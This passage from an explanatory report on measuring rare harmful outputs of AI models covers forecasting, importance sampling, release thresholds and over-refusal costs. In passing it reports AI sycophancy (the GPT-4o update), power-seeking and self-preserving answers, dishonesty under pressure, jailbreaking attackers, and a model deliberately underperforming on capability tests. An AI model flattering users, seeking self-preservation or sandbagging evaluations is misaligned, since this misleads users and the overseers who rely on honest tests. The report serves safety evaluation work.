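| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.05 (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.41 to the score, which multiplies −log p by two thirds. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would therefore lead to a harmful output about one time in eight, although no test prompt did so more than about one time in 100.

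The same line gives the share of prompts above any chosen elicitation probability. About 1 prompt in 47 million would have an elicitation probability above 0.5, and the hypothetical assistant would receive one roughly every five days. This forecast extrapolates more than four orders of magnitude (powers of ten) beyond a test of 1,000 prompts, but Jones and colleagues tested the method over at most three orders of magnitude.

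Small changes in the highest scores have large effects on the forecast. If the top 1 in 1,000 had reached 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would have been 0.04. If it had reached 0.02, the forecast would have been 0.29. Fitting ten scores instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write many prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They did this for two Claude models from 2024 and for the corresponding models before safety training.

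The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. Although the probabilities are very small, errors that large matter to a developer who needs to know whether a failure will occur once a day or once in ten years.

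The straight-line forecast underestimated the true value in 34% of cases. An unbiased method would do so half the time, so the forecast tends to be too high. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the true value in 72% of cases. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a system look safer than it is.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because computing it takes a single pass through the model. But a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and searched for a telltale keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5 were correct 75% of the time.

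The researchers also tested whether instructions that gave Claude various jobs and personalities would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports an average forecasting error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But many of those questions had already drawn the bad answer in the test, so there was less to forecast. On questions where no test prompt had pushed the probability of the bad answer above 0.5, the advantage was much smaller, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18.

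All of these experiments drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same distribution, but forecasts can have large errors even then. In a later test, described in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) randomly split real users' prompts marked as toxic in WildChat and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

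Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three causes. Chance variation in the top scores tends to make the forecast too high, which is consistent with Jones and colleagues finding that only a small share of forecasts were underestimates. If the true tail curves away from a straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the test lacks a rare, risky kind of prompt, the forecast is too low.

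That last error could arise if, for example, 1 prompt in 5,000 used a trick that gave it an elicitation probability of 0.6. A test of 1,000 prompts would have an 82% chance of containing none of these, so its ten highest scores would usually come from ordinary prompts and might lead to the forecast of 0.13 in the table. A set of 100,000 prompts would contain about 20 that used the trick, so the highest elicitation probability would be at least 0.6. The prompts about dangerous substances were probably more alike than real users' prompts, because for each substance a single model wrote all the prompts from the same instruction.

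As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its riskiest prompts fall closer to a straight line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They tested the method only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that training against a risk score can lower the score without making the model safer.

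### Importance sampling

Both repeated sampling and the forecast need accurate elicitation probabilities, which can take thousands of answers per prompt. Importance sampling needs fewer. Evaluators draw answers from a second model that produces the harmful behaviour much more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model is to give it.

Let p_target(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and q(y | x) the probability that the less safe model does. After drawing k answers from the less safe model, the estimate is

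p̂(x) = (1/k) × Σ [p_target(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)] × h(x, yᵢ).

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and the less safe model gives it half the time. Each time the answer appears in a sample from the less safe model, its weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If it appears 500 times in 1,000 draws, the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001, which is the original model's true probability. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Sampling from the original model would take about 10 million answers to reach the same precision.

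In practice, the saving is far smaller, because harmful answers take many forms and their weights vary widely. Angell and colleagues report matching the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. For example, they estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

Their comparison is less reliable for the rarest failures. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary answers per request, and a request whose true probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing none in that many. The researchers left out requests with a reference value of zero, so among very rare failures they kept only those that happened to occur in the 10,000 answers.

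Importance sampling can also miss a form of harm that the less safe model seldom produces. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers of types A and B, each with probability 1 in 10,000. The less safe model gives type A half the time but type B only once in 100,000. In 1,000 draws there is a 99% chance that type B never appears, and the estimate is then about half the true value. If type B does appear, its weight is 10 and the estimate is about 50 times the true value. These errors average out over many repetitions, so the method is unbiased, but a developer who runs it once will probably get an estimate that is too low.

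Evaluators also need to compute the probability of each answer under both models. The method Angell and colleagues used requires access to the original model's parameters, so an outside auditor can't apply it to a commercial model without the developer's help.

Harmful outputs during a test are a smaller problem for text than for agents. A grader can read a harmful answer and delete it, but an agent made to fail more often could do real damage during the test. This is partly why Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation.

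An earlier study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), applied importance sampling to prompts instead of answers. It estimated how often a random prompt would make a very small model choose a particular next token (a word or fragment of a word). Wu and Hilton selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured by running about 4.3 billion random prompts. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling, which searched for prompts that favoured the chosen token and corrected for the bias this introduced, gave the best estimates.

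This approach works only if the search finds at least one prompt that causes the failure. If a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase that the search doesn't find, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating from it, which doesn't require finding an example. In their tests, this method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

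Angell and colleagues combined importance sampling with extreme-value theory to predict the riskiest prompt in a new set. They used a random 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But each request had 25 rewordings, so almost every request in the 70% also appeared in the 30% with different wording. The result shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests, which is much easier than predicting the effect of new kinds of request.

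### Rare failures in closed models

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs only a model's answers, so they could apply it to commercial models. They studied excessively long answers, which waste computing power but are not harmful in the sense used here.

The method reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare ones. In one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 that drew the longest answers. They made variations of these prompts, keeping only variations whose answers were at least as long as the shortest answer in the group of 100, until they had 1,000 prompts again. They repeated this twice more. By then, 33.5% of the prompts drew answers of at least 20,000 tokens. Each selection had kept one prompt in ten, so the estimated probability for an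 original random prompt was

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%.

This took 3,700 answers, and the same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced only about one answer that long.

The random prompts were strings of word fragments chosen with the help of a small open model, and most looked nothing like a user's message. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as controlled comparisons, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

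Applying this to harmful outputs would also require a severity score that rises gradually, as answer length does, but some harms have few intermediate stages. If a model either refuses completely or gives full instructions, a prompt that nearly caused a failure gets the same score in the early selections as one that didn't come close.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

These methods all estimate the probability of a failure that the evaluators have already defined. A developer also needs to know how much harm might come from kinds of failure that have not yet appeared. Ecologists cataloguing species in a forest face the same problem when they estimate how many of the remaining animals belong to species they haven't seen.

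The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the total probability of all unseen kinds as

N₁/n,

where n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. The reason is that each kind seen once would have been new if its single example had been the last observation. The share of such examples therefore estimates the chance that the next observation will be new.

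Suppose the developer grades a million responses and finds 300 harmful ones, which reviewers sort into 40 kinds. If 12 of those kinds appeared only once, the estimated probability that a response contains an unseen kind of failure is 12 in a million. That rate implies 120 such responses a day, or 4% of all harmful ones.

If the three harmful responses in the original sample of 10,000 were all of different kinds, the estimated rate for unseen kinds would be 3 in 10,000, the same as the measured harm rate. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the developer would have no reason to think the list of harms is nearly complete. If the sample had no failures, the estimate would be zero, which would be as misleading as reporting a harm rate of zero.

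The estimate also depends on how reviewers define a kind of harm. If one reviewer counts all bad medical advice as one kind and another separates it by illness, the second will find more kinds that appear once and predict more unseen harm. Reviewers can also count a new kind only if they recognise it as harmful. An automated grader instructed to look for 20 known harms may miss every instance of a harm that isn't on its list.

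Colombi and colleagues also point out that the total doesn't show how the probability is divided among the unseen kinds. The 120 responses a day could all be of one kind, or they could be of 1,200 kinds that each occur about once in ten days. The developer could probably find and fix the first, but would struggle with the second. The researchers therefore construct an upper bound on the probability of the most common unseen kind.

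If the number of possible kinds is unlimited, no bound can work from the sample size alone, as explained earlier. Their solution is to use the failures that did appear. Let S be the average number of kinds of failure per response, which the sample can estimate. For large samples and a small error chance α, any valid bound must in some cases be at least about

[log(S/α) + log n − log(log n)] / n.

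With a million responses, S = 0.0003 and α = 0.05, this is about 6 in a million. The paper's own bound also accounts for uncertainty in S, and with the paper's simulation settings it is 7.3 in a million. The developer could then say with 95% confidence that no unseen kind of failure occurs more than 73 times a day. For a single kind of failure that was named before the test and did not appear in it, the rule of three would give a limit of 30 times a day.

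Colombi and colleagues suggest collecting data until the bound falls below a chosen limit. To rule out any unseen kind of failure more common than one in a million responses, the developer would need to grade about 9 million responses, almost a full day's traffic. The calculation assumes that responses are independent, that different kinds of failure occur independently of each other, and that reviewers make no mistakes.

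### Attackers, new uses and correlated failures

A real attacker can reword a request after each refusal and keep whatever works, whereas Jones and colleagues modelled people who send many prompts without learning from the answers. In the forecast above, about 1 prompt in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.13. An attacker who found one of these prompts and sent it 17 times would have at least a 90% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

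The attacker could also publish the prompt. If 100 of 10 million daily prompts had an elicitation probability of 0.13, they would produce about 13 harmful responses a day. If copying raised the number of such prompts to 10,000, or 1 in 1,000, they would produce about 1,300 a day with no change in the model. The earlier forecast would then be too low, even if it had been right for the earlier traffic.

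New uses can change the prompts even when nobody intends harm. If the developer lets the assistant send emails, a test based on earlier conversations contains no failures that involve sending them. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, but prompts that closely match later use overall can still misrepresent its rarest failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two collections of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their highest risk scores, if the number of prompts is large enough.

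The formula for the chance of at least one failure doesn't hold when failures are correlated. Suppose the invented assistant fails on average once in a million responses, or ten times a day. If the failures are independent, almost every day has some. But they might instead all come from a software fault that occurs on one day in 1,000 and causes 10,000 failures that day. The average is still ten a day, but the chance of any failure on a given day is 0.1%, and about 69% of years would pass without one. A developer who graded all 10 million responses from an ordinary day would find no failures, and the rule of three would wrongly put the average rate at no more than 0.3 in a million. Grading more responses from the same day wouldn't help, because the effective sample size for this kind of failure is the number of days.

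## Setting thresholds for fixing, releasing or holding back a system

A threshold is the harm rate at which a developer changes its decision, for example from releasing a system to holding it back. Whether a rate of 0.03% is too high depends on how bad each harmful response is, what it would take to prevent, and what people lose if the developer restricts or delays the system.

### When a fix is worth making

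Let V be the number of responses per day, Δp the reduction in the harm rate that a fix brings, and s the cost of an average harmful response. The fix is worth making when

V × Δp × s > the daily cost of the fix.

The cost of a fix includes building and running it, as well as over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. Over-refusal costs V × (1 − p) × b × c, where V is the number of responses, p is the harm rate, b is the share of harmless responses the fix wrongly blocks, and c is the cost of each wrongful block.

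Suppose the developer of the invented assistant considers a filter that catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it would stop 2,400 of the 3,000 harmful responses and block about 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly four harmless responses blocked for every harmful one stopped. If the filter costs almost nothing to run, it is worth having as long as a harmful response is at least about four times as bad as a wrongful block.

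If running costs matter, the developer has to convert everything to the same unit. If the filter costs $5,000 a day to run and each wrongful block counts as a 10-cent loss, the total cost is $6,000 a day, or $2.50 per harmful response prevented. That price is worth paying to prevent a wrong dose for a child, but may not be worth paying to prevent a crude insult.

The same comparison gives a threshold for the harm rate. If e is the share of harmful responses that the filter catches, and running costs are negligible, the filter is worth using when the harm rate is above about

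p* = (b/e) × (c/s).

| How bad a harmful response is, in wrongful blocks | Harm rate above which the filter is worth using | Harmful responses per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125% | 12,500 |
| 4.2 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.00125% | 125 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000125% | about 1 |

The acceptable rate of harmful outputs depends on how severe the harm is. An assistant that produces 3,000 mild insults a day may not need a filter, while one that encourages two suicides a day probably does.

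The developer often doesn't need to know the rate precisely. In the running case, the confidence interval is 620 to 8,800 harmful responses a day. To justify the filter, a harmful response would have to be about 20 times as bad as a wrongful block at the lower end, and about 1.4 times as bad at the upper end. A developer who thinks a harmful response is 100 times as bad should install the filter at either rate, so grading more responses first would only delay the fix.

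Accounting for severity can also change which of two fixes is better. Suppose the 3,000 daily harms are 1,000 insults, 1,000 wrong doses and 1,000 messages encouraging suicide. The developer judges an insult to be as bad as 1 wrongful block, a wrong dose as bad as 20, and a message encouraging suicide as bad as 500.

| Harm | Weight | Stopped by filter A | Stopped by filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
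| Wrong doses | 20 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Messages encouraging suicide | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| Total number | | 2,400 | 900 |
| Total weighted by severity | | 221,000 | 450,000 |

Filter A reduces the harm rate by 80% and filter B by 30%, but B prevents about twice as much harm when harmful outputs are weighted by severity. The weights are invented, and people will disagree about them. But a developer who uses the unweighted rate is also choosing weights, because they are counting an insult as equal to encouragement of suicide.

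Most filters have an adjustable cut-off, so the developer must also choose how strict to make them. Suppose a stricter setting of the original filter catches 99% of harmful responses but wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. Each day, it stops 570 more harmful responses and blocks about 490,000 more harmless ones, or 860 for each extra harmful response stopped. The average across all the harmful responses stopped is much lower, because it includes the 2,400 that the gentler setting already stops while blocking far fewer harmless ones. The developer should tighten the filter only until the benefit of stopping one more harmful response no longer outweighs the harm of blocking the additional harmless ones.

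### What a wrongful block costs

Wrongful blocks tend to fall on harmless requests about sensitive topics, because a filter rarely mistakes a question about spreadsheets for a dangerous one. In the earlier breakdown of the assistant's traffic, about 100,000 responses a day concerned sensitive topics. If all 10,000 wrongful blocks fell on these, the assistant would refuse about one in ten legitimate requests on them, even though the filter's overall error rate is 0.1%. The people affected might be nurses asking about overdoses, or people in crisis who have nobody else to talk to. Refusing them could do serious harm, so the developer shouldn't assume that every wrongful block is a minor annoyance.

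Refusals can also restrict political speech. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that a model that declines to criticise politicians may suppress expression in every product built on it. Users may not notice, because they seldom see how another model would have answered. A developer that counts only complaints will therefore underestimate this harm.

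Evaluators can measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a test that pairs such prompts with genuinely unsafe ones, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything or by answering everything. The page covers 81 models and marks the test as saturated, which usually means that the best models score too close to the maximum to tell apart. A good score therefore no longer shows that over-refusal is rare in ordinary use. For the filter above, the developer would do better to read a random sample of blocked responses and count the harmless ones.

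### A rule for release

A release decision also has two possible errors. The developer can release an unsafe system, or it can delay a safe one. The loss ratio L is the cost of the first error divided by the cost of the second. Kaur derives a release rule from it. Release is the better choice when

P(unsafe) × cost of releasing an unsafe system ≤ P(safe) × cost of delaying a safe one,

where both probabilities take the test results into account. Dividing both sides gives

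P(unsafe) / P(safe) ≤ 1/L.

If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as costly as a needless delay, the odds that the system is unsafe have to be no more than 1 to 100. Those odds are the odds before the test, O₀, times the likelihood ratio of the result, so the ratio must be no greater than

τ = 1/(L × O₀).

For a test with no failures, this sets a minimum sample size:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)],

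where p_u and p_s are the unsafe and acceptable failure rates, as before. The table gives Kaur's figures for a loss ratio of 100 and even odds before the test, with an acceptable rate half the unsafe one. It adds the results of the same formula for other assumptions.

| Unsafe rate | Clean responses needed, L = 100, even odds | L = 100, odds of 9 to 1 that the system is safe | L = 10,000, even odds |
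|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 478 | 1,829 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 4,813 | 18,407 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 48,156 | 184,193 |

The required sample size depends far more on how rare the harm is than on the loss ratio L. The sample grows with the logarithm of L, so making an unsafe release 100 times worse only doubles it, while making the harm 100 times rarer multiplies it by about 100. People who disagree strongly about how bad a harm is may therefore still agree on how much testing it needs.

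The rule also applies when a test finds failures. With 3 failures in 10,000, the likelihood ratio between rates of 0.06% and 0.03% is 0.40, as calculated earlier. If the two rates were equally likely before the test, the developer should release the assistant only if the loss ratio L is 2.5 or less. If L is 100, the developer should hold the assistant back and test further.

The weakness of this rule is that someone has to choose L and O₀. A developer that assumes before testing that its system is almost certainly safe can justify release with very little testing. It may also choose a low loss ratio because it bears the losses from a delay, while users bear much of the harm from an unsafe release. Kaur recommends publishing both numbers with the result, which would at least let readers substitute their own.

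A high loss ratio isn't always the cautious choice, because people keep using some system during a delay. If the current version produces 6,000 harmful responses a day and the new one would produce 3,000, each day of further testing leads to 3,000 more harmful responses than releasing the new version would. Delay is much safer when the new system adds an ability that the old one lacked, such as making payments. Delay is less necessary when the developer can release to a few users first and withdraw the system quickly.

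### Act, clear or collect more data

A developer can also set a threshold and compare the whole confidence interval with it. If the interval lies entirely above the threshold, the developer fixes the system or holds it back. If the interval lies entirely below, the system passes the test. If the threshold falls inside the interval, the developer collects more data.

For a system that produces 10 million responses a day, a threshold of 0.05% is equal to 5,000 harmful responses a day. If 3 of 10,000 graded responses are harmful, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.006% to 0.088%. This range includes the threshold, so the result is undecided. If the developer grades 50,000 responses and finds 15 harmful ones, the observed rate is still 0.03%, but the interval narrows to between 0.017% and 0.0495%. It is now entirely, but only just, below the threshold, and one more harmful response would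 have left the result undecided.

| Responses graded | Clear | Collect more data | Act | Chance of clearing if the true rate is 0.03% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 failures | 1 to 10 | 11 or more | 5% |
| 50,000 | 15 or fewer | 16 to 35 | 36 or more | 57% |
| 200,000 | 80 or fewer | 81 to 120 | 121 or more | 99% |

With 10,000 responses, an assistant whose rate of harmful outputs is comfortably below the threshold will almost never pass the test. A developer planning such a test should use the last column to choose a sample size. Otherwise, it may spend money on a test that is too small to show whether the assistant is below the threshold.

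Fifteen failures in 50,000 also just meet Kaur's release rule. The likelihood ratio of a 0.06% rate to a 0.03% rate is almost exactly 1 to 100, which is the rule's limit for a loss ratio of 100 and even odds. The two rules agree here by coincidence, because the interval rule always uses 95%, whether the harm is an insult or a death, while the release rule requires stronger evidence as the loss ratio rises.

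The interval rule is therefore incomplete until the developer decides what to do while a result is inconclusive. For mild harms, the developer might release the system and keep counting harmful outputs. For severe harms, it should hold back a new system until the result meets the threshold for release, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer also needs to set the sample sizes in advance. If it checked the interval after every few responses and stopped as soon as the result met the threshold, an unsafe system would have many chances to pass by luck.

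### Thresholds in use

Three published thresholds are hard to compare because they measure different things. MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, gives its top AILuminate grade to systems with a low share of violating responses. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI limited how often its models may answer requests they should refuse. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a minimum for recognising young people in crisis.

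| Standard | What evaluators count | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MLCommons, grade of "Excellent" | Responses to test prompts that violate its rules | Below 0.1% |
| xAI, August 2025 | Restricted requests that the model answers | Below 5% |
| Common Sense Media, severe harms | Clear crisis disclosures that the product detects | At least 95% |

An "Excellent" grade on AILuminate requires a violation rate below 0.1%. The official English test has 12,000 private prompts, so this allows at most 11 violating responses. The grade depends only on the observed rate, so a system with a true rate of 0.15% would still earn "Excellent" about 5% of the time. Under the three-way rule, a system would pass the 0.1% threshold with 5 or fewer violations and clearly fail it with 20 or more. Grader errors matter even more. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,000, a system that never broke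 the rules would average 12 apparent violations and miss the top grade about half the time.

The other four AILuminate grades are relative. MLCommons compares each system with a reference built from the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. "Very Good" means less than half the reference's rate of violations, "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times that rate, "Fair" means more than 1.5 and up to 3 times, and "Poor" means more than 3 times. If the reference had a rate of 1%, a system with 1.4% would be "Good". If a later reference had 0.4%, the same system, unchanged, would be "Poor". Relative grades help buyers choose between products, but they don't show whether any of the products is safe enough. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* also says that a good grade does not mean a system is free of risk.

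The 5% ceiling comes from xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025). The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the criterion as "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". xAI later published its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* in December 2025 and another edition in June 2026, so the ceiling may no longer apply.

A 5% ceiling gives little protection against someone who can try repeatedly. At an answer rate of 4.9%, a person who sent 60 requests would have a 95% chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts were independent. According to the post, xAI did not specify whether the ceiling covers jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

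That ambiguity made no difference for Grok 4 on xAI's main test. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a test of thousands of plainly criminal requests in several languages, with another model grading the responses. Grok 4 answered 0% or 1% of them, to the nearest percent, with or without jailbreaks. But on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks using tools, the rate was 14% without jailbreaks. That is almost three times the ceiling, if AgentHarm's tasks count as restricted requests. A threshold can't settle a release decision unless the developer also says which test it applies to.

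### The 95% standard for young people in crisis

Common Sense Media reserves its strictest standard for five "Red Line" harms, which include suicide, dangerous drugs and disordered eating. It requires chatbots to detect at least 95% of clear disclosures of these harms. It says it doesn't demand perfection because people also make mistakes, but that a missed crisis can be fatal. The 95% minimum doesn't imply a 5% harm rate, because a chatbot could miss a crisis without writing anything harmful, for example by answering a suicidal teenager kindly but suggesting no help.

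In the institute's October 2026 test, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and clinicians often judged the substance of its answers to be good. Yet it fell below the 95% detection threshold on three of the five Red Lines: suicide and self-harm, impaired reality (psychosis and mania), and disordered eating. It might have passed if the threshold had been based on harmful outputs instead.

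As reported earlier, 74% of the responses that should have offered a crisis resource did so after the launch. The interval is about 67% to 80%, far below 95%, so chance does not explain the overall shortfall. The evidence of a shortfall is weaker for the suicide and self-harm category alone, where 88% of responses offered a resource and 77% named a hotline. The smallest number of prompts that fits both percentages is 26, with 23 and 20 successes. If there were 26 prompts, the interval for the 88% runs from about 70% to 98%, which includes 95%, so the three-way rule would require more data. A product that detected exactly 95% of crises would miss at least 3 of 26 about 14% of the time.

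Showing that a product meets the standard also takes many prompts. Even with no misses, a category would need 72 prompts for the whole 95% interval to lie above 95%. An organisation that puts vigilance first can defensibly fail a product on an inconclusive result, provided it says that the product has not yet been shown to meet the standard, rather than that it definitely falls short.

There is also reason for caution because the institute did not measure how often its scorers agreed. It ran the two rounds of tests weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model could explain some of the differences between them. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* notes that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute. This is a conflict of interest, but it is unlikely to have biased the institute in OpenAI's favor, since the result is critical of ChatGPT.

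The overall rating of "Unacceptable Risk" came from a separate table that combines severity with likelihood. A harm with negligible consequences never rates above "Low", even if testers expect it to occur. A severe harm rates "High" if it is unlikely and "Unacceptable" at any greater likelihood. The table doesn't give percentages for words such as "unlikely", so two assessors could agree on the rate and still give different ratings. Common Sense Media acknowledges that its ratings rest on judgment. It also gives more weight to a failure rate when millions of young people use the product, for the same reason that the cost formula multiplies by V.

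### Why catastrophic harms have capability thresholds

For the worst harms, such as help with a biological weapon, developers' safety frameworks mostly set capability thresholds rather than a maximum failure rate. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, lists twelve developers with such policies and dates the idea to 2023.

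One reason is that the acceptable rate would be too low to test. Suppose society would accept at most one catastrophe in 100 years from the invented assistant. By the rule of three, the developer would need 300 years of traffic without a catastrophe to show that the rate was below this limit. Even then, the rate could rise the next year because of a single determined attacker.

Capabilities are much easier to measure than rare harmful outputs, because a capable model succeeds often. In the Grok 4 tests, xAI removed the safeguards and asked the model difficult questions about practical virology. Its two versions scored 60% and 71%, compared with 22.1% for human experts. A few hundred questions are enough to establish a gap that large. If a model can't help with a weapon even when it complies, the developer doesn't need to know how often it would refuse.

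Capability thresholds can also give early warning. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) states that its approach identifies highly capable models before the relevant risks emerge. With a harm-rate threshold, the developer might not learn that its model had exceeded the limit until after someone was hurt.

A capability is not in itself a risk, as xAI acknowledges in its model card, and many people use the same knowledge for medicine. Once a model crosses the capability threshold, the developer has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, which depends on how often they fail. xAI responded to Grok 4's biology scores by adding filters, so the model's safety then depended on how well those filters and its refusals worked. A model could also stay below the threshold by deliberately doing badly on the test.

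The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes this approach in its safety and security chapter. Developers who sign that chapter agree to define measurable tiers, based on what a model can do, for each systemic risk they identify. At least one tier must be one the model hasn't reached. Developers can use other criteria where tiers don't suit the risk. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

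The code sets no percentage, so each developer chooses its own threshold. This flexibility is sensible while nobody knows the right numbers, but a developer can comply with a weak threshold as long as it justifies the choice. METR (2025) published an example framework, drawn mainly from the code, with sections on deciding whether risks are acceptable and on estimating when models will reach higher tiers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats setting risk criteria as unfinished work.

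### Whether one failure is too many

Many people reject the idea of an acceptable rate for harms such as encouraging a child's suicide. Tom Seigel, who directs the institute at Common Sense Media, argued that ChatGPT should provide crisis resources "in 100% of the cases", according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate takes a similar view of safeguards for teenagers.

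There are good arguments for this position. If a harm is bad enough, the cost formula gives a threshold close to zero. One confirmed failure also proves that the system can behave this way, and the same message may cause the same failure again. And developers who accept a rate in advance may stop investigating the failures that fall within it, and so treat two deaths a year as normal even if an engineer could have prevented both in an afternoon.

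But no finite test can show that a system never fails, so this rule would forbid every release. Trying to eliminate harmful answers can also remove helpful ones. In the earlier example, people in acute crisis send the assistant 100 messages a day, and 40 of them get harmful answers. Refusing all 100 would prevent those 40 answers but also remove the other 60, some of which may have led people to get help. Whether refusing saves lives depends on how good those 60 answers are and what people do when they are refused, and an absolute rule ignores both.

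The institute's own 95% standard shows that even strong critics need a number when they have to pass or fail a product. If the assistant detected 95% of its 100 daily crisis messages, it would still miss about 1,800 a year, so meeting the standard is no reason to stop improving it. "One is too many" is most defensible as a rule for when to investigate. Every confirmed severe failure should lead someone to find the cause and look for an easy fix, but the decision to withdraw the whole system should still depend on the rate, the severity and the alternatives.

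### When thresholds become targets

Developers who aim for a published threshold may reach it without making people safer. A chatbot could meet the 95% detection standard by adding a hotline number to every response. In the October test, ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although clinicians thought none of them needed one. Common Sense Media worries that teenagers who keep seeing such referrals will have stopped reading them by the time they need one. It also warns that companies can raise benchmark scores without removing the harm the benchmarks are meant to measure.

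A pass mark can also remove a developer's reason to improve a model that already passes. A model that answers 4.9% of restricted requests and one that answers 0.1% are both under xAI's ceiling. A developer that follows the cost rule still has a reason to make the safer model, because each harm prevented has value whether or not the model already meets the threshold.

Secret thresholds are worse, though, because a developer can move them after seeing the results. If a threshold is published, outsiders can at least notice the change. xAI's 2025 framework also set a limit of less than 1 in 2 for dishonest answers on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Grok 4 met it with 43%, which suggests the limit was lenient. When xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, it argued that the model's MASK results were not a serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant.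 Because xAI had published the limit, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* could object that it had no exception for coding models.

Evaluators can make thresholds harder to game by keeping the test prompts private, as MLCommons does with its official set, and replacing them regularly. They should also pair each limit on harm with a limit on over-refusal, so a model can't pass by refusing more or attaching a warning to everything.

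### Two decisions at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI's own account, reports that the standard evaluations looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the evaluation and trial results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

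No threshold could have stopped the release, because OpenAI wasn't measuring the relevant rate. But the release rule can take account of testers' doubts even without a harm rate. Suppose testers express such doubts before half of all bad updates and a tenth of good ones. If one update in ten is bad, their doubts multiply the odds of a bad update by five, from 1:9 to 5:9. OpenAI should then have waited if releasing a bad update would do more than 1.8 times as much harm as a needless delay. These figures are invented, but delaying a chatbot's new personality by a week does so little harm that almost any realistic figures would favour waiting. OpenAI later promised to let such qualitative concerns block a release even when the measurements look good.

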